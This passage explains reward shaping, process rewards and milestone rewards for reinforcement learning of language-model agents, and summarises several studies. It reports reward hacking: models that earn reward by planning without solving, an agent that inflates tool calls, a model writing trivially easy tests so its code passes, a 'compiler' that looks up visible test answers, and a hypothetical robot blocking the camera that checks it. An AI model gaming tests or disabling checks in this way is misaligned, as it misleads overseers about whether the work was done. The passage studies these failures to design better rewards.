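For example, a robot carrying a parcel might have $\Phi = 0$ at the store, 1 at the line and 2 at the bay, with $\gamma = 1$. The robot earns $1 - 0 = 1$ for driving from the store to the line and $2 - 1 = 1$ for driving on to the bay. It earns $1 - 2 = -1$ for driving back from the bay to the line, so a loop from the line to the bay and back earns 0, however often the robot repeats it.

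The potentials also cancel over a whole run. For a run that starts in $s_0$ and ends after $T$ steps in $s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The designer normally sets the potential to 0 in every state where a run can end. The shaping rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every run from the same start, so they don't change which policy is best. They can still speed up learning, because the robot earns a reward for reaching the line long before it first completes a job.

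For the same reason, a designer can't use shaping to express a preference about the path. Suppose the designer lowers the potential by 3 whenever the robot is on the wet patch with a parcel. The robot loses 3 as it drives in and gets 3 back as it drives out, so the total reward for the direct route doesn't change. With an ordinary penalty for each wet cell, the robot doesn't get the lost reward back, so the penalty can make the dry route better.

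The designer therefore has to choose between a reward that is guaranteed not to change which behaviour is best and one that can make the robot stay dry. The designer has to specify the second kind correctly, because the agent will change its behaviour in response to it. The same is true of a worker's pseudo-reward, which is meant to make some exit states more attractive than others. Penalties are somewhat safer than bonuses because the robot can't gain by collecting them repeatedly, but it can still avoid them by leaving the parcels in the store.

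### Process rewards in language models

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that an outcome reward encourages a language model to guess the answer and make up the reasoning. A process reward also scores the steps. HiPER works out each step's credit from the final reward, so it doesn't use a process reward.

Uesato and others studied step-level rewards in 2022. Lightman and others built on this approach in 2023 by having people label each step of many mathematical solutions. They published the labels as the PRM800K dataset and used them to train a process reward model, a network that scores new steps. Later researchers tried to avoid the cost of human labelling by generating labels automatically, for instance by running the model many times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer. According to *Modularized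 Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), labels made this way are often worse than human ones.

Process reward models first proved useful for choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 answers to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. On the MATH benchmark, the answer with the best step scores was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single answer.

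Training a model on scores from a process reward model has been much less successful than using the scores to choose among finished answers. The paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lists such training among its failed attempts. Choosing leaves the answers unchanged, but training changes them to raise their scores, so the model has many chances to learn to produce steps that the reward model overrates.

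### When the process reward rose and the results fell

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, observed this problem in an agent that edits film trailers. It had four types of task: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them (the rough cut), and adding sound and transitions (the fine cut). The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

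They compared ordinary GRPO, which uses only the outcome reward, with a version that adds a process reward. After every turn, a language model scored the agent's action, taking into account what the agent's tools returned. The training program compared each score with the scores for the same turn number in other runs of the task. Turn $t$ of run $i$ then received the credit

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}},$$

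where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ compares the run's final result with the others and $\lambda$ is the weight of the process reward. A different model judged the finished trailers.

With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising throughout the 50 training updates, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent had learned to inspect more images, reason at greater length and call more tools. It averaged 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 for the agent trained only on outcomes, and it often ran out of turns or other resources before submitting anything.

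In another version, the researchers kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30, and trained on outcomes alone from then on. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of runs that hit a limit.

| Training | Choosing shots | Fine cut | All tasks | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
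| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

The agent with the fixed weight did worse at choosing shots than before training. A simple program scores this task by comparing the chosen shots with the released trailer, so the decline wasn't a matter of the second judge's taste. The agent scored 0.482, about what an agent would get by selecting every shot on offer (0.478).

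Reducing the weight on process rewards to zero brought scores back level with outcome rewards alone on the three shorter types of task, with averages of 0.568 and 0.559 respectively. The largest gain was on the fine cut, where even the fixed weight beat outcome rewards. These tasks are the longest, taking the untrained model about 87 turns. Their runs also contain a more even mixture of good and bad turns, which an outcome reward doesn't distinguish. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is partly why process rewards helped most there.

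The researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a designer with a new task might have to watch a run fail before knowing when to reduce it. They repeated the evaluation four times but don't report repeating the training, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

Much of the behaviour that the process reward encouraged persisted after the reward's weight reached zero. The agent still looked at far more images and reasoned at greater length than the one trained only on outcomes. This is encouraging for habits that help with the task, but a habit that doesn't help, such as keeping parcels dry, might fade once nothing rewards it.

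### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

In the trailer experiment, a turn's process credit depended only on that turn's own score. Standard reinforcement learning also gives a step credit for the rewards that come after it, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this summing is the main reason process rewards fail in training. If a good step earns up to 1, an answer of 50 steps can earn up to 50, whether or not it needed them all. Their method, PURE, judges an answer by its lowest-scoring step instead. If $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the step scores and step $w$ has the lowest, the credit for step $t$ is

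$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

The worst step and the steps that led to it share the penalty, and later steps receive neither reward nor penalty. An answer's value stays within the range of a single score, however many steps it has.

In practice, PURE uses a softer version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then adds up the results as usual:

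$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i.$$

As $T$ approaches 0, only the lowest score counts.

One of their training examples shows the difference. The model has to rotate a complex number around a point. It writes three planning steps and six that carry out the plan, and makes its first mistake in step 5. The table uses $T = 1$ and omits the comparison with other answers.

| Step | Score | Credit when summed | Credit in PURE |
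|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first mistake) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step rewards makes the plan much more likely and the attempted solution less likely. The plan alone would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole answer, so a model can earn more reward by planning and never solving anything. Cheng and colleagues saw models learn to do this. PURE makes every step of the failed answer less likely, and step 5 most of all.

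Training with summed process rewards collapsed at the start across three base models. With PURE, process rewards did about as well as rewards for correct final answers, in 30% as many training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also received correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the data, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

Taking the minimum can favour answers that stop early, because they have fewer chances of a low score. The three planning steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the whole answer. Cheng and colleagues observed models that wrote only one step, or none, and adjusted how PURE compares answers partly to prevent this. Occasional rewards for correct answers should help too, since a plan without an answer can't receive them.

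Taking the minimum score suits requirements that every part has to meet. If the robot makes three dry deliveries scored at 0.9 and one wet delivery scored at −0.5, the sum is still 2.2, while the minimum is −0.5. The minimum works less well when mistakes can be repaired, because an agent that enters a wrong command, notices and corrects it would still get the score of the wrong command.

### Milestones that a program can check

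A model that judges steps may give a high score to a step that achieves nothing. An alternative is to reward the agent only when it reaches a milestone. Three methods from 2026 do this, but only one checks the milestones against the environment.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, use tasks that already come with checks for the final state. For example, a user asks an agent to move the wake-up alarm to 06:00 and to disable two other alarms, called Gym and Work. Three checks decide whether it has succeeded. During training, ProCredit runs all the checks after every turn and rewards the change in the fraction that pass:

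$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad c = 0.5.$$

Disabling the Gym alarm earns a reward of 0.167, and enabling it again loses 0.167, so the agent can't gain reward by repeatedly switching it off and on. Reading the list of alarms earns nothing.

ProCredit uses potential-based shaping, except that it doesn't set the potential to 0 at the end, so an agent that fails keeps the reward for what it got done. An agent that only reads the list scores 0, one that forgets the Work alarm scores 0.333, and one that completes the task scores 1.5 (1 for success and 0.5 for progress). Success always scores more than failure, and Ma and colleagues show that the best policies stay the same if the task is solvable.

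If success is never certain, rewarding partial progress can give a higher average reward to a plan that succeeds less often. A plan that succeeds half the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$. One that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise passes two of the three checks averages $0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 0.333 = 0.8$.

AppWorld tests agents on tasks across several simulated apps. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ProCredit completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5% for the best method that used only outcomes. The lead shrank to about one point with a 9-billion-parameter model and almost nothing with a 35-billion-parameter one, although ProCredit stayed ahead on a harder test set too. Larger models fail less often, so there is less information to recover from their failures.

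The timing of the credit mattered. Adding the final progress to each run's total, without crediting the turns that produced it, gave 65.4% with the smallest model, slightly below plain GRPO's 66.3%. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.95$ lowered ProCredit's results by 3 to 13 percentage points, because early turns received less credit in longer runs and the agents learned to skip steps that the harder tasks required.

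ProCredit can reward only what is visible in the state its checks examine. For example, a parcel in the bay looks the same however the robot brought it there. Ma and colleagues also exclude from the progress measure any check that already passes at the start, as a rule like "leave the other alarms alone" would. Breaking such a rule could affect the final outcome reward but not the intermediate rewards.

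*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADMIRE, a method that trains agents to operate phone apps and doesn't need ready-made checks. A language model reads a successful run and lists its milestones, such as "search button clicked". It revises the list when the agent finds a better route. The agent earns a milestone's reward when the description of its action is similar enough in meaning to the next milestone on the list. After each match, the method moves on to the next milestone, so the agent can't earn the same milestone's reward twice. In failed runs, every step also earns a base reward equal to the fraction of milestones reached.

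Zheng and colleagues call these milestones verifiable, but the program compares two pieces of text and doesn't check the phone itself. An agent that described a click correctly but missed the button could still earn the reward.

On the AndroidWorld benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 44.0% of tasks when trained with ADMIRE, compared with 39.7% when trained with outcome rewards and 36.2% with process rewards. Of the 21 hardest tasks, the ADMIRE model completed four (19.0%), the untrained model three (14.3%), and the model trained with outcome rewards two (9.5%). These differences are only one or two tasks, so they are weak evidence about long tasks in particular.

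Unlike the trailer-editing agent, ADMIRE did no worse when the researchers kept the weight of its intermediate rewards constant. This is probably because its milestones come from successful runs and each is rewarded only once, whereas the trailer agent's judge could repeatedly reward turns that made no progress. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

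*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies milestones from the runs themselves, without a judge or any extra checks. It collects eight runs of a task and merges the states they share into a graph. A state becomes a candidate milestone if successful runs visit it, and a candidate trap if only failed runs visit it and they keep returning to it. It rates a milestone as more reliable if runs that pass through it succeed unusually often, and if the move into it worked better than other moves from the same state.

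MileGPO needed those precautions to outperform GraphGPO, the method it builds on. With every candidate weighted equally, the agent succeeded on 89.7% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 91.5% and 74.8% in the researchers' own runs of GraphGPO. With the precautions, MileGPO reached 94.6% and 78.6%. The WebShop gain is less certain, because GraphGPO's developers originally reported 78.65%.

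MileGPO's reward isn't potential-based shaping, as the paper acknowledges. It rewards moves towards a milestone but doesn't penalise moves away from it, so a loop from $\Phi = 1$ to $\Phi = 2$ and back would earn 1, where potential-based shaping would give 0. The method limits this problem by not adding up these rewards over later steps and by comparing only moves from the same state.

Milestones taken from successful runs also reflect the agent's habits in those runs. If the robot went through the water on every successful delivery, the wet patch could itself become a milestone.

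### Approving a step without rewarding what follows

An agent can also use an early step to weaken the checks on later ones. Suppose a camera detects wet steps, and the robot can block it with a parcel. This takes a few moves but prevents every later penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow, so it makes blocking the camera more likely.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking: at least two of the steps are necessary for the undeserved reward, and neither is enough alone. Their method trains each step only on its own reward and adds an approval score, in which an overseer estimates how useful the step will be later. The agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

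$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The overseer has to give the approval without seeing what the action led to. The robot would then block the camera only if the overseer thought it was a good idea, since it gets no credit for the penalties it avoids.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. Averaged over ten training runs, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues also report that multi-step reward hacking can return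 if the approval depends on observed outcomes.

An agent trained with this method won't learn an excellent strategy that its overseer fails to recognise, and the researchers don't recommend the method for current systems, whose risks they consider limited. It also doesn't address single steps that look better than they are. The trailer-editing agent's extra inspections seem to be such steps, because the judge could rate each one highly on its own, regardless of later turns.

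In a hierarchy, a step could be a whole subtask or a single move. If the overseer approves whole subtasks, such as "take the parcel to the bay", the manager has no incentive to set up a later trick. But a worker trained in the ordinary way over the 250 moves of that subtask could still learn to block the camera. Approving every move would close this gap, but it would require 2,000 judgements per run.

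### When every part passes and the whole fails

Each of the robot's deliveries can pass a test for a dry parcel in the bay, even if the colours arrive in the wrong order. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in software. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and repeatedly run one set of tests, which checked the required features one at a time. A hidden second set used the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

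The reward hacking gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 43 percentage points. The written specification covers everything in the hidden tests, and each task comes with a program that passes both sets.

All the agents came close to passing every visible test, but the gap between their visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the task, measured by the length of the researchers' own program. Under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" looked up the answers to the visible tests. Letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably shrink the gap and sometimes widened it.

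The gap is not necessarily due to reward hacking, since an agent that honestly tries to build a database but fails to make its features work together will have one too. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill were part of the cause. The lookup table is clearly a trick, but in general the gap alone isn't enough to tell a trick from an honest failure.

The result matters for hierarchy because a manager that rewards each worker for finishing its own part relies on the same kind of test. Larger programs have more connections between parts, and Zhao and colleagues think the number of connections grows much faster than the number of features to test. A worker could pass its own test every time while the connections stayed broken, much as the book summariser lost details that mattered only in later chapters.

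But the correlation with size doesn't show that dividing a task causes the gap, because the tasks varied in length and difficulty, not in how many levels the agent had. Size also accounts for only part of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$), and the researchers note that some of the larger tasks are modular, which makes them easier to divide. A sensible division might even reduce the gap, if the manager also tested how the parts worked together. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to flat and hierarchical agents built on the same model and compare their results on the hidden tests.
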